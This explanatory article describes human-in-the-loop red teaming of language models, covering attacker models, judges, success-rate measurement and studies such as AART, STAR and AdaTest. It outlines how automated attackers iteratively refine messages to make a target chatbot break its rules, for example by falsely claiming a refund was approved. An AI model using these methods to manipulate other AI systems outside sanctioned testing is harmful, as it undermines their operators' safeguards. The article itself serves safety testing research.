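# Human-in-the-loop red teaming with AI-generated attacks

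## Where people enter an automated red-teaming pipeline

In human-in-the-loop red teaming with AI-generated attacks, a language model writes attacks on an AI system, and people decide what to attack, which attacks to send, how to reword them and which apparent successes are real. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to learn how it fails. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system".

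Red teamers can adapt to the system they are testing, whereas a benchmark puts the same fixed questions to every system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this adaptability as a key advantage. It also warns that finding nothing does not show that the risk is low, because testers with little access or few resources often miss bugs. Current practice mixes hand-written and machine-written attacks, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

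### The automated loop

Suppose a bank puts a support chatbot on its website. The chatbot is allowed to explain fees and opening hours, but not to promise refunds or recommend investments. The bank wants to know whether a customer can get it to break these rules.

The chatbot is the *target*, the model or application under test. The target includes the bank's written instructions to the model, as well as settings such as the randomness of its replies, because changing any of these can change how it fails. A second language model, the *attacker model*, writes messages meant to make the chatbot break its rules. Each message or conversation is a *candidate attack* until someone knows whether it works. The attacker model usually generates variants from a *seed*, which is an example or instruction, such as a short complaint about an overdraft fee. The *judge*, a classifier or another language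 model, checks whether the chatbot's reply is a failure.

*Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) describes the cycle that most automated systems share. The attacker model writes a first attempt, and the software sends it to the target. The judge evaluates the exchange and returns its result to the attacker model, which adapts the attempt and tries again. In the bank's case, the first message might simply demand the fee back. The chatbot declines, and the judge returns a zero. In the second round, the attacker model uses its first message, the refusal and the score to revise the attempt, adding that a branch employee has already approved the refund. If the chatbot confirms that the money is on its way, the judge returns a one.

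In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) had little success sending an attacker model's first drafts straight to their targets, and had to run the drafts through a refinement loop. Not every pipeline has such a loop. In their review of 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 190 of them automated, evaluation ranged from a yes-or-no flag after the fact to a numeric score used to guide the next attempt.

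The usual summary of a run is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the number of successful attacks divided by the number sent. If $P_1,\dots,P_n$ are the attacks, $L(P_i)$ is the target's reply to the $i$-th, and the judge $J$ returns 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, then

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J(L(P_i);P_i).$$

An ASR means little unless its author states all three ingredients in the formula. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Comparison requires valid measurement* with two hypothetical attack methods that score 65% and 40%. Nobody can conclude that the first method is better without knowing that both rates estimate the same thing. They also distinguish the judge from the criterion it stands in for. The bank cares whether its chatbot promised a refund, but a crude judge that looks for the word "refund" would count a polite refusal as a failure.

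Yield, coverage and diversity capture information that the ASR leaves out. Suppose the attacker model sends 200 messages to the bank's chatbot and the judge flags 12 replies, for an ASR of 6%. A staff member spends an hour and a half reviewing the 12 and finds three false alarms. Seven of the other nine come from rewordings of a single trick that produces a refund promise, and the last two are unrelated failures. *Yield* is the number of distinct, confirmed failures per hour of human work, or per query. Here there are three such failures, so the yield is two per hour. *Coverage* is the share of the intended topics, formats and user groups that the attacks reach. If the bank listed ten topics to test and the messages touched six, coverage is 60% on topics. *Diversity* is how much the attacks differ from one another, and it is probably poor here because seven of them reword the same trick.

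### Five places for a person

A person can enter this pipeline at five points. At each one, they make a different decision and see different information on the screen.

At the *scope filter*, before any attack exists, people edit the lists of topics, formats and regions from which the attacker model will work. The bank's staff might remove mortgages, which the chatbot does not handle, and add complaints in Spanish. AART, a Google Research method for generating adversarial test sets, has its human filter here. Whoever sets the scope also does part of the judge's work. CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes red teaming as built around a threat model, an account of the system, its relevant weaknesses and the situations in which they could arise. The threat model determines which tests are in scope and what counts as harm.

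In *candidate selection*, a person reads attacks that the attacker model has written and chooses which to send. They don't yet know how the target will answer, so each choice is a prediction. The interface can help. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) built a system for testing a shopping assistant. A model proposes three messages at a time, each with a strategy label and a one-sentence rationale, and the tester can send one unchanged, ask for others or ignore them all. Discarding weak candidates raises the attack success rate even if the target has not changed.

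The same screen usually allows *editing*, where a person changes the wording of an attack. A bank employee might take a stilted complaint about an account type the bank does not offer and rewrite it the way customers write. Editing can also start earlier, with the material the attacker model works from. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) gave 11 industry practitioners an interface for writing personas, short descriptions of an imagined attacker or ordinary user. A language model rewrote seed prompts from the persona's point of view, and the practitioners then refined the results.

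*Verdict review* takes place after the target has replied. A person checks whether the attack was valid and the reply a real failure, using the transcript and, usually, the judge's verdict. In Park and colleagues' system, that verdict includes a failure type, the turn where the failure occurred and a risk level, and the tester confirms or dismisses it. For the bank, the reviewer might find that the chatbot offered a link to the complaints form and the judge wrongly classified this as a promise of money. A reviewer who sees only flagged transcripts can remove false alarms but can't find failures the judge missed. Off-the-shelf software does not make this step easy. CSET surveyed 18 tools that can run tests directly against a target and found that more than half included AI scorers, but none provided explicit infrastructure for human scoring.

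Lastly, people can *feed choices back to the attacker model*. A person reviews the model's attempts and their results, then decides what it should learn from. Bank staff tired of refund tricks could leave them out of the next batch of seeds and add the single message that drew out investment advice. The feedback can range from changing an example in a prompt to retraining the model. A later version of Park and colleagues' system uses a lighter form, in which the model that proposes messages receives the conversation so far, including whatever the tester chose to send, and bases its next suggestions on it.

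### Crowdworkers and generators

The two best-known early papers on red teaming language models both date from 2022, and the automated one came first. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) were responding to earlier work in which annotators wrote test cases by hand, at a cost that limited the number and variety of cases. They used Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, both as the basis for the target chatbot and as the attacker. A smaller classifier, which they trained on human attempts to provoke chatbots, judged whether each reply was offensive.

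They began by giving Gopher a one-line prompt for a list of questions to ask someone, and sampled half a million questions. Of these, 3.7% drew an offensive reply, which gave them 18,444 failures without a person writing any of the questions. They then tried three ways of using the judge's scores. One put successful questions into the prompt as examples, another fine-tuned the attacker model on them, and the third used reinforcement learning, with the judge's score as the reward and a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. With the weakest penalty they tried, the attacker model's questions drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but they had mostly converged on one theme, and 78% contained the word "invisible".

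For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers, who manually produced 38,961 attacks on models of up to 52 billion parameters. The workers held open-ended conversations with an assistant, picked the more harmful of two replies at each turn and rated their own success at the end. The team used those choices to train a model that scored harmlessness, which helped make the target models safer, but did not train an attacker model on them. The team called its approach "expensive (and possibly slow)" at scale, and cited Perez and colleagues' work as a sign that automation could help.

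The case for combining people and generators rests largely on four complaints, two or three of which are less one-sided than they sound.

Cost is the most obvious limit on human red teaming. Ganguli and colleagues paid most workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations. At that rate, the whole collection would cost roughly $58,000 to $74,000, excluding researchers' time. A large laboratory can afford that once, but it is much harder to afford for a bank that wants to repeat the test whenever its chatbot changes.

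People also repeat themselves. Some crowdworkers reused a fill-in-the-blank request, changing only one word each time, which makes sense when the pay is per task. About 80% of the attacks came from about 50 people. The "invisible" questions show that generators can be just as repetitive or worse. But with a somewhat stronger penalty, Perez and colleagues' attacker model matched human-written questions from an earlier dataset in both difficulty and diversity, so on that evidence neither people nor generators have a general advantage.

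The third complaint is about exposure to harmful text. Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues (2023), in *AART*, mention toxic content, fatigue and the extra burden on testers from marginalized communities, and Deng and colleagues cite distress from prolonged sessions. Ganguli and colleagues surveyed their workers and found mostly low levels of negative emotion. But their testers could choose topics they could tolerate, and the reviewers' well-being survey was optional, so the result may not apply to people who must read whatever a generator produces. Machine-written attacks spare people the writing, but anyone doing candidate selection or verdict review still has to read harmful text.

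The remaining complaint, by contrast, is that generators have limited creativity. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) says automated attackers tend either to repeat known strategies or to produce novel attacks that do not work. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) reports that some researchers consider human input indispensable for this reason, and CSET likewise says that generative AI struggles with creativity. These claims are mostly based on experience rather than measurement, and better models have since replaced the ones they describe. Of the four reasons, this one seems the most likely to go out of date.

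### What "human in the loop" leaves open

Researchers use "human-in-the-loop" for different arrangements. *AutoRed* (2025) uses it for experts who write the attacks themselves, without a generator. *No Offense Taken* (Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku, 2023) likewise contrasts "human-in-the-loop" test writing with automated generation. Purpura and colleagues use it for people who guide an automated generator. Their example is AART, where they say people help select relevant attacks or filter out weak ones. The AART paper, however, describes people filtering lists of topics before any attacks are generated.

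People may also be involved in pipelines that aren't described as "human-in-the-loop". Perez and colleagues wrote the prompts for their attacker model by hand, typically after a few minutes of looking at samples and adjusting. To test how much such wording matters, Feffer and colleagues adapted instructions from five real red-teaming exercises into 45 versions, changing which harm each version named and how precisely. They kept the attacker model, the refinement method and the judge the same through 22,500 attacks on five targets, and properties of the instructions still predicted the success rate. They conclude that automation "does not remove humans from the loop". If so, nearly every pipeline involves a human somewhere, and the phrase "human-in-the-loop" hardly distinguishes one from another.

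A bank could describe its testing as human-in-the-loop if its staff spent ten minutes on a topic list, or if they read every flagged transcript. If they only write the list, they influence what the attacker model writes about, but the bank doesn't know whether the reported failures are real. If they only read the transcripts, their verdicts may be sound, but the attacks they are judging may have been badly chosen.

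Even within one system, people can be active at one stage and nearly absent at another. Park and colleagues had 71 students, most of them new to red teaming, test the shopping assistant with AI help at several stages. When choosing attacks, 21 students used none of the AI's suggestions, 33 used only suggestions, and 17 mixed them with messages of their own. At the reporting stage, a model drafted an account of each finding for the student to check and correct, and students submitted 150 of 160 reports unedited. Some of those drafts were no doubt fine, but there is no way to tell from an unedited report whether the student checked it, and one student admitted to not having spent much time thinking about the reports when working with the AI.

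## Setting the scope before any attack is written

Someone has to tell an attacker model what to write about before it starts. Google's *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI*, a guide for developers, bases this brief mainly on the product's safety policy and the range of ways people will use the product, including unusual ones. The policy matters because everything it forbids is a failure to test for. For the bank's chatbot, the brief includes the policy's rule against promising refunds and the use case of overdraft complaints in English and Spanish.

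People have to set the scope of a red-teaming exercise because software can't do it for them. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* points out that an automation framework can't tell its users which flaws to look for, and that such tools help most when someone has already set clear bounds for the exercise. Choosing the wrong scope also undermines the work that follows. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* gives the example of a tool that tricks an office assistant into emailing out confidential information. If the team's main concern is whether the same assistant might destroy digital infrastructure on its own, with no attacker involved, it could run that tool flawlessly and get an accurate attack success rate but learn little about that risk.

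### How AART works

AART is the usual example of a method that puts human effort into setting the scope. It is part of a wider move at Google from writing adversarial test data by hand to generating it (Google Research, 2023). Radharapu and colleagues intended it for teams with a new application and no suitable test set. They demonstrated it on an imaginary product, an English-language text generator with users around the world, whose developers worry most about people seeking help with dangerous or illegal activities. They used Google's PaLM model for all the generation.

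The method has four steps. In the first, *problem definition*, developers and other stakeholders choose the dimensions along which the attacks should vary. The demonstration used three dimensions: harmful activities (which the paper calls policy concepts), kinds of text to request (task formats) and geographic regions. A person then writes a short instruction for each dimension, and the model answers with a list. In the demonstration, the instructions were to list 100 broad concepts of crime or illegal activity, 100 kinds of written text, and the world's regions and subregions as the United Nations defines them.

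People carry out the second step, *problem scoping*, which is the scope filter. They read the model's lists, remove or prioritise entries, and decide how many prompts to generate for each.

The model writes the prompts in the third step, *query generation*. For each run, a program takes one harmful activity, draws three formats and three regions at random, and inserts them all into a long instruction. The model must write prompts with local slang, place names and other regional detail, and use a persona to make the request more specific. It must also name the region and format it has used and explain why the prompt is harmful and why it suits the region. It writes most of this before the prompt. The idea comes from chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model sets out its reasoning before its answer. As a useful by-product, every prompt comes with labels.

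The fourth step, *dataset review*, uses those labels. A developer can count them to check whether the set covers the intended activities, formats and regions, and Radharapu and colleagues present the fact that this needs no further human evaluation as an advantage. But because the model wrote the labels, the counts show what the prompts were meant to contain, and someone still has to read some of the prompts to check that they match their labels.

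The demonstration ran the generation step twice for each of the 70 harmful activities on the list. These 140 runs yielded 3,269 prompts, or about 23 per run. The parser discarded 144 lines of broken output, so 95.8% of the lines were valid. That figure measures only formatting, because a badly chosen or harmless prompt could pass the parser as easily as a good one.

### What people do not do in AART

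None of these steps includes the human selection of attacks that Purpura and colleagues attribute to AART. People edit the lists before any attacks are written, and the method then tallies the attacks' labels.

In their demonstration, Radharapu and colleagues also skipped editing the model's lists before feeding them into the generator, because they wanted to show how wide a range of prompts it could produce. They call human review critical in real applications, but they didn't compare filtered and unfiltered lists, so the paper doesn't show how much the review helps.

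The title of the fourth step, "Review Adversarial Dataset", could cause the misreading because it sounds like people reading through attacks. Written attacks can also influence human decisions indirectly. A team can look over a finished set and then revise the topic lists, the proportions or the generation instruction, and it can add topics where earlier evaluations found failures. These changes affect what the model writes next, but they don't select the best candidates from the current batch.

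The difference matters because discarding weak candidates tends to raise the attack success rate, so a reader who relied on Purpura and colleagues would expect AART to contain evidence of such a rise. Radharapu and colleagues report no attack success rate in AART, nor any other results from sending the prompts to a target. They say AART helped Google launch several products with better safety measures, but they give no figures. Evidence about choosing among written candidates has to come from other studies.

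### Filtering the lists by hand

The paper's appendix prints the demonstration's three lists, so it's possible to do the job that its authors skipped. There are 70 harmful activities, 74 formats and 26 regions. (The instructions asked for 100 of each of the first two, and the model fell short.)

A few deletions are obvious. "Circuses" and "landfills" are not crimes, and "kidnapping" and "kidnappings" are both on the list. The formats include a sentence the model wrote to introduce more examples, evidently left in by mistake. They also include "formal", "technical" and "social media", which are categories from the original instruction. If each run draws three formats at random from 74, about 22 of the 140 runs will include at least one of these four entries, and the generator will be asked to write in something that isn't a format.

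Striking entries also changes the share of prompts that each topic receives. Each entry gets two runs, or about 47 prompts, regardless of how serious or common the activity is. Kidnapping gets about 93 because the model listed it twice. Striking "circuses", "landfills" and one of the kidnappings removes six runs and roughly 140 prompts, and cuts kidnapping's share by half.

Entries that aren't mistakes cause the larger distortions. Seven of the 70 activities concern drugs, and another seven concern animals, counting circuses and horse racing. Each group therefore gets a tenth of the prompts, while murder and cyberterrorism get one entry each. Suppose a reviewer makes the three deletions, reduces the drug entries to manufacturing, trafficking and possession, and combines "animal abuse", "animal cruelty" and "animal neglect" into one entry. If every run still produces the same number of prompts,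 the mix changes as follows.

| | Lists as generated | After three deletions | After merging similar entries too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful activities | 70 | 67 | 61 |
| Generation runs | 140 | 134 | 122 |
| Prompts | 3,269 | about 3,130 | about 2,850 |
| Share on kidnapping | 2.9% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Share on drugs | 10.0% | 10.4% | 4.9% |
| Share on animals | 10.0% | 9.0% | 6.6% |

The obvious deletions barely change the mix, and they slightly raise drugs' share of it. Merging entries changes it more, but sensible reviewers could disagree about which ones to merge. A pharmacy's chatbot, for example, might need all seven drug entries. A team can also leave the list alone and set the number of prompts per entry directly, which AART allows.

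Even entries that seem easy to delete can be worth a second look, because a legal activity can still lead the generator to a real misuse. The demonstration's output includes a question about getting away with doping racehorses, which probably came from the "horse racing" entry. If circuses are deleted because they are legal, horse racing and smoking should be deleted by the same rule. The model may have listed circuses because of how they treat animals, so a careful reviewer might replace the entry with a more precise one, such as illegal trade in wild animals, rather than lose the test.

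Omissions are harder to catch than bad entries, since a reviewer pruning a list only sees what is on it. This list lacks bribery, extortion and arms trafficking. All three appear in a second list that Radharapu and colleagues produced with similar instructions and included in the same appendix. Whether a crime gets tested can therefore depend on small differences in wording, or on chance. Asking for the list two or three times in different words and comparing the answers would take little effort and would help the reviewer find missing entries.

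The regions need the most work. Some entries overlap, since Africa, Northern Africa and Sub-Saharan Africa are all on the list, and three countries (Canada, Mexico and the United States) are listed alongside whole continents. The proportions are also unlikely to suit a product with a global user base. Oceania and its parts take up five of the 26 entries, although well under 1% of the world's people live there, while India shares a single entry with the rest of South-Central Asia.

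The output was also lopsided. Mexico, Europe, Africa, Asia and Micronesia made up 53.4% of all region mentions, whereas an even spread would have given any five regions 19%. Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to keeping every region on the list. Their counting method probably contributed too, because they searched for region names. A search for "Asia" may also pick up "Southeast Asia", while a prompt that mentions only Rome adds nothing to the count for Southern Europe. Still, a reviewer who removed the continents, kept their parts and weighted them by expected number of users would get a very different test set. The harmful activities were similarly uneven. Hate crimes, fraud, violence, murder and cockfighting accounted for 31.6% of mentions, though few product teams would rank cockfighting among their five greatest concerns.

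A set can also cover every list and still miss most combinations. The three lists allow 134,680 combinations of activity, format and region, about 41 for every prompt in the demonstration. So the set might show that a target handles fraud or press releases badly, but it is much too small to test every kind of crime in every format and region.

### What the demonstration measured

Radharapu and colleagues measured coverage instead of attack success rate, by searching for keywords from the three lists. They compared their set with samples from four public datasets. RealToxicityPrompts consists of text fragments that tend to draw toxic continuations from language models. ParlAI Dialogue Safety contains offensive messages that people wrote to slip past a classifier of offensive language. Bot-Adversarial Dialogue contains messages that people wrote to provoke chatbots. The fourth is the dataset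 Ganguli and colleagues collected from crowdworkers. Radharapu and colleagues also built a fifth comparison set by adapting the one-line prompts of Perez and colleagues to the new scenario and giving them to the same PaLM model. The figures below are keyword matches relative to the number of prompts.

| Test set | Written by | Prompts | Activities | Formats | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | mined from existing text | 4,291 | 0.102 | 0.013 | 0.015 |
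| ParlAI Dialogue Safety | people | 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.017 |
| Bot-Adversarial Dialogue | people | 2,361 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.027 |
| Ganguli and colleagues | people | 38,961 | 0.032 | 0.006 | 0.016 |
| Adapted from Perez and colleagues | model | 3,899 | 0.210 | 0.009 | 0.000 |
| AART | model | 3,269 | 0.384 | 0.148 | 0.410 |

AART leads in every column, but the comparison heavily favours it because the four public datasets came from projects with other aims. Someone trying to make a chatbot say something offensive has no reason to ask for a press release or mention Polynesia. Radharapu and colleagues acknowledge this. They included the datasets to warn developers against reusing an old test set for a new product, and the results support that warning.

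The adapted prompts are a closer match, since the same model wrote the attacks and the instructions specified the same kind of harm. But none of the four instructions mentioned regions, so a score of 0.000 for regions is unsurprising, and only one called for different forms of text.

Every row also has the problem that the keywords come from AART's own lists, which only AART's generator was given in its instructions. A prompt about a circus would count towards coverage of harmful activities. The most informative contrast is probably 0.384 against 0.210 for activities, because both generators were told to write about crime, though only one had the word list. The table is good evidence that a model will use the topics it is given, which a developer needs to know before putting effort into a scope, but it is weak evidence that the resulting tests are better at finding failures.

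In another respect, keyword counting understates AART's coverage. A request to write a poem doesn't match the keyword "poems", and many prompts named a city where the keyword list named a region. The paper therefore adds a manual check of 120 prompts, 20 with a keyword and 20 without for each of the three dimensions. Of these, 92.5% were of good quality and would be useful for adversarial testing. The intended activity appeared in 99.2% and the intended region in 96.7%, so the coverage of regions was much better than the keyword-based figure of 0.410 suggests.

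Formats were the weak point, with only 85.0% of the sample using one plausibly. The most common failure was a bare question about how to get away with something. The generation instruction was to write prompts about "committing or getting away with" each activity, so this human-written phrase probably caused some of the failures. Randomly pairing formats with activities caused others. For example, the model produced requests for software patch notes about robbing a tourist and for a Creative Commons licence that explains where to buy drugs. Real attackers are unlikely to write either. A reviewer could have prevented both by ruling out certain pairs of format and activity, which can't be done by deleting single formats or activities.

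The 92.5% figure also needs some caution. The sample was not random, since half of it had to contain a keyword, and the paper gives no criteria for "good quality". More importantly, any judgment that a prompt is useful for testing is a prediction until someone sends it to a target. Some prompts could also be read as innocent requests. In one, a scholar was documenting hate crimes against an ethnic group in Ethiopia, and a target that helps may be responding correctly. Instructing the generator to include local detail and realistic context will produce more of these borderline cases, and someone has to judge them when the replies come in.

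### Other ways to give a generator its scope

Google used AART to produce training data for *ShieldGemma* (2024), a family of models that classify harmful content. It limited the scope at the start to four types of harm (hate, harassment, sexual content and dangerous content) and to English. A model then generated topics and subtopics within those limits. The published description includes no separate step for people to edit these lists before queries are written. The process produced 50,000 user inputs and 50,000 input-response pairs, spread evenly across topics, harm types and uses. Spreading them evenly is also a scoping decision, and it isn't obviously right for testing a particular product, where some harms matter more than others.

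*The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025) reports that human evaluators identified seed prompts that might violate each of Amazon's dimensions of responsible AI. A model then wrote variants of the seeds, and the prompts that drew a prohibited response became the examples for the next round. A seed gives the generator much more information than an entry on a topic list, because it shows the tone, length and trick of an attack. But seeds may also narrow the search, because the generator will tend to imitate them and each round favours whatever has just worked. Perez and colleagues' attacker model similarly settled on questions containing the word "invisible". Repeating the process for every dimension ensures that each one is tested, but the attacks within a dimension may still be similar.

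### People writing within a fixed scope

The same kind of structure can guide human testers. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) used software to generate assignments for people to carry out. Each assignment combined up to five parameters: a rule from the target chatbot's safety policy, a level of adversariality (low, medium or high), a use case such as looking for information, a topic, and, for the rules on hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group. The software chose most of the values at random. The tester picked the topic and then tried to make the chatbot break the rule, in conversations that averaged about 16 turns.

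After the scope has been set, STAR reverses AART's division of labour by having people write the attacks, which takes far more human time. In STAR, 225 people spent 1,614 hours producing 8,360 dialogues, or about five an hour, and annotation took another 1,622 hours. AART produced 3,269 prompts in 140 runs of a model. The numbers of dialogues and prompts aren't directly comparable, because each AART prompt is a single unsent message, whereas a STAR dialogue includes the target's replies and human verdicts on them.

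To see whether the assignments steered the testers, Weidinger and colleagues sorted dialogues from several sources into 20 clusters by meaning. The sources included Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers and a public contest at the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference. STAR's three largest clusters concerned gender bias, racism and medical topics, in line with its instructions. Testers in the other two projects had more freedom. Ganguli and colleagues' workers mostly sought help with malicious acts, sexual or creative writing, and crime, while the DEF CON contestants mostly asked about the model's training, passwords and personal data.

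STAR's dialogues were no more spread out, though. Its three largest clusters held 56% of them, compared with 52% for Ganguli and colleagues' and 43% for DEF CON's. So the structured instructions directed testers to the intended areas, but there is little evidence here that they broadened coverage. The comparison is loose because the projects tested different models for different purposes. A firmer test would give two groups of testers the same target and only one group the structured instructions.

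Random combinations also let a team look for patterns afterwards. Weidinger and colleagues found no significant difference in failures between races or between genders taken separately. Their statistical model fitted the results significantly better when it included combinations of the two, and the target was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. A tester choosing freely might not have tried enough combinations to reveal this. AART's random draws would allow a similar analysis of broad groups of topics if a team sent the prompts and judged the replies.

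In STAR, the scope also affected the verdicts, because the assigned demographic group determined who judged the dialogue. Annotators from the group under attack found a violation in 50% of the hate-speech dialogues, compared with 41% for annotators outside it. Membership made no significant difference to writing the attacks, where testers from the group broke the assigned rule in 26% of their attempts and other testers in 29%. If this holds elsewhere, a team with few people from an affected group would do better to ask them to judge replies than to write attacks.

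People can only follow so many instructions at once, so Weidinger and colleagues stopped at five parameters. They warn that a rigid assignment may make it harder for specialists to use their expertise, in which case the assignment can serve as a suggestion. Generators have similar limits, since AART's model often failed to follow the format. For a hybrid approach, Weidinger and colleagues propose that automated tools explore the combinations while people define the areas of risk and handle edge cases.

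Their clusters also include conversations that ordinary users had flagged for undesirable chatbot behavior, and none of the red-teaming sets matched these closely. Of the 3,165 flagged conversations, 954 fell into a cluster about advice and recommendations, where STAR had only 52 dialogues. Another 426 concerned images and software, and STAR had none. Many of the flags may have been complaints about poor answers, which a safety test can reasonably leave out. But a scope based only on a policy document will reflect the failures its writers thought of, so a team with a product already in use would benefit from reading its users' complaints before settling the scope.

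## Choosing which candidates to use

The best-documented procedure for choosing among written candidates comes from testing ordinary language software, where a failure is usually a misread sentence rather than a dangerous answer. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) describes AdaTest, a tool in which a language model proposes tests and a person decides which to keep. Ribeiro and Lundberg mostly tested classifiers, such as Microsoft's commercial service for labelling text positive, negative or neutral. The procedure also suits a chatbot if a judge can score its replies.

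### The AdaTest loop

A test in AdaTest consists of an input and an expectation about the output. For example, the classifier should not label "I am a racial minority" as negative. Each test also has a failure score, here the classifier's confidence in the label "negative", so a high score means the target fails the test or comes close.

1. The user opens a topic containing a few tests, which can all be ones the target passes.
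2. The software puts seven of them into a prompt as a plain list, and a language model (GPT-3 in the studies) continues the list. The software typically collects 25 to 150 continuations.
3. It runs all of them on the target and sorts them by failure score.
4. The user reads the first few, keeps those that are valid and on topic, and files them in the current topic or a new subtopic.
5. The kept tests become material for the next prompt, and the loop starts again.

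Ribeiro and Lundberg give the example of a topic on sensitive statements, which they started with tests from an older suite that had found no such failures in commercial classifiers. One round of suggestions revealed several, including the one about being a racial minority. The user ignored another high-scoring suggestion, "I am tired of being silenced", because negative is a reasonable label for it. The failure score could not show that the test was wrong rather than the classifier.

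Users can also keep tests that the target passes, because these can lead to tests that it fails. One participant, looking for negative remarks that the classifier would mistake for positive ones, kept four suggestions one after another. The classifier's confidence in "positive" was 0 for the first, then 0.28, 0.6 and 0.94.

This kind of climbing needs a score with intermediate values. A judge that answers only yes or no gives a near miss the same zero as a firm refusal. The graded judge that Feffer and colleagues used scored replies out of ten and counted six or more as a success, so a reply that scored five might point to a promising seed.

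AdaTest's users see a candidate only after the target has answered it, so they choose which candidates to keep rather than which to send. Sending every candidate makes sense when queries are cheap and harmless, but not if the bank's chatbot could issue real refunds or the bank could afford only a few hundred queries. The kept tests also can't be used to compute an attack success rate, since users kept them largely because the target failed them. Ribeiro and Lundberg avoid this problem by measuring yield, as failures found per minute.

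### What the user studies measured

In the first of two controlled studies, ten people with a background in machine learning looked for failures in the sentiment classifier and in GPT-2, an early text generator tested as an autocomplete tool. They had eight minutes per task and used either AdaTest or CheckList, an established framework in which people write tests by hand, often with templates. Ribeiro and Lundberg built a matching interface for CheckList, randomised the order of the tools, and did not count invalid tests or near-duplicates. Participants found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. A participant did worse with AdaTest in only one case, by a single test.

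In the second study, 24 people with no technical background looked for acceptable political statements that a toxicity classifier would flag. They found failures ten times as fast with AdaTest as when they typed statements into a box that showed the classifier's prediction at every keystroke. But everyone used AdaTest second, after five minutes of practice on the same topic. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that learning could account for at most a factor of 2.5, which would still make people four times as fast with AdaTest.

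The paper's main claim, that AdaTest makes people 5 to 10 times more effective, combines these two results. Both studies measured how much the generator helps people by comparing AdaTest users with people who wrote their tests themselves. Neither study ran the generator without a person choosing among its candidates, so the results don't show how much human selection improves on the generator alone. Measuring that would require comparing selected candidates with unselected ones.

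If a test depends on realistic users, the people choosing candidates should know those users well. In the second study, half the participants were progressive and half conservative, and each tested statements from both sides, role-playing the side they disagreed with. Six other people then judged whether they could see themselves posting the statements, and they said yes about twice as often when the tester shared their politics. In STAR, by contrast, members of a demographic group were no better than outsiders at writing attacks about it. The tasks probably explain the difference, because STAR's testers only had to make a chatbot break a rule, while the second study's participants had to judge what a real person would say.

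### Asking the generator for something specific

AdaTest's users steer the generator mainly through the tests they keep, and they have to guess what it will treat as similar. To give users more control, Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues built AdaTest++, described in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023). Users can type requests in plain language and can always see the topic tree, with counts of passed and failed tests. They can also mark a test "Not Sure" instead of pass or fail, which sends it to a separate folder for later.

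Rastogi and colleagues then watched six researchers who study algorithmic harm use a prototype, and turned their habits into five fill-in templates. With one template, the user requests a test in a given style about a given subject. With another, the user gives the generator a sentence with a gap to fill, to check whether a failure depends on one detail. Users who have run out of ideas can use a third to request a list of the kinds of test that a domain might need.

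Six practitioners from a technology company tried the finished tool for 30 minutes each. Three looked for identity-based bias in Microsoft's sentiment classifier, and three looked for false answers from a question-answering bot built on GPT-3. They found an average of about 0.8 failures a minute, across 26 topics. Earlier research on bias had paid little attention to some of these failures, such as those on statements about Catholicism and gun control. The rate is within the 0.6 to 2 that Rastogi and colleagues give for the original AdaTest, whose participants had an easier job because each task came with one topic and some starting tests. The study had no control group, so it can't show that the additions helped.

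In its classifier task, variations on tests already in the topic produced an average of 11.6 of each participant's 27.6 failures, more than the templates or the participant's own writing did. In the bot task, they produced only 5 of 19.6. The classifier group started with 13 topics, some of which already contained tests, while the bot group started with two examples in an otherwise empty tree. Varying kept tests probably produces more failures once a team has a decent collection.

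Participants also put more tests in the "Not Sure" folder in the bot task, 6.3 per person compared with 1.6. Many were questions of taste, such as which brand of phone is better, and participants could not tell what a good answer would be. With only "pass" and "fail" available, they would have had to guess, and a wrong guess would have influenced the next round of suggestions.

The study's most worrying finding is confirmation bias. Two participants who suspected that the bot couldn't do arithmetic ignored the problems it got right and did not save them. That's natural when looking for failures, but saved failures alone can't show whether the bot gets half of all sums wrong or one in fifty. Software can easily fix this by logging every candidate that runs, along with its result, even if no one saves it.

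### Failures that AdaTest left behind

Users of a loop like this have to decide when to stop, and a lack of new failures may only mean that the generator is no longer suggesting tests in the right areas. Ribeiro and Lundberg repeatedly tested a model that detects duplicate questions, retrained it on the failures they found, and stopped when new ones became hard to find. In *Collaborative Development of NLP models*, Khani and Ribeiro (2023) took the data from six of the topics in that work, which they call concepts, and continued with a different tool, CoDev. It quickly exposed about five further kinds of bug in each concept, with many failures of each kind.

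CoDev orders its candidates differently. It trains a second model on the user's labels for one concept and compares that model's predictions with the target's. If $\hat f$ is the target and $\hat f_i$ is the model for concept $i$, then the chance that a candidate $x$ reaches the user is

$$\Pr(x)\propto\left|\hat f(x)-\hat f_i(x)\right|.$$

CoDev shows the user candidates on which the target model and the concept model disagree, since at least one of them must be wrong. The target may have failed, or the concept model may not yet have learned what the user wants, and the user's label helps in both cases. The user rejects candidates that fall outside the concept and labels the rest. CoDev also shows some candidates on which the models agree, because both can make the same mistake.

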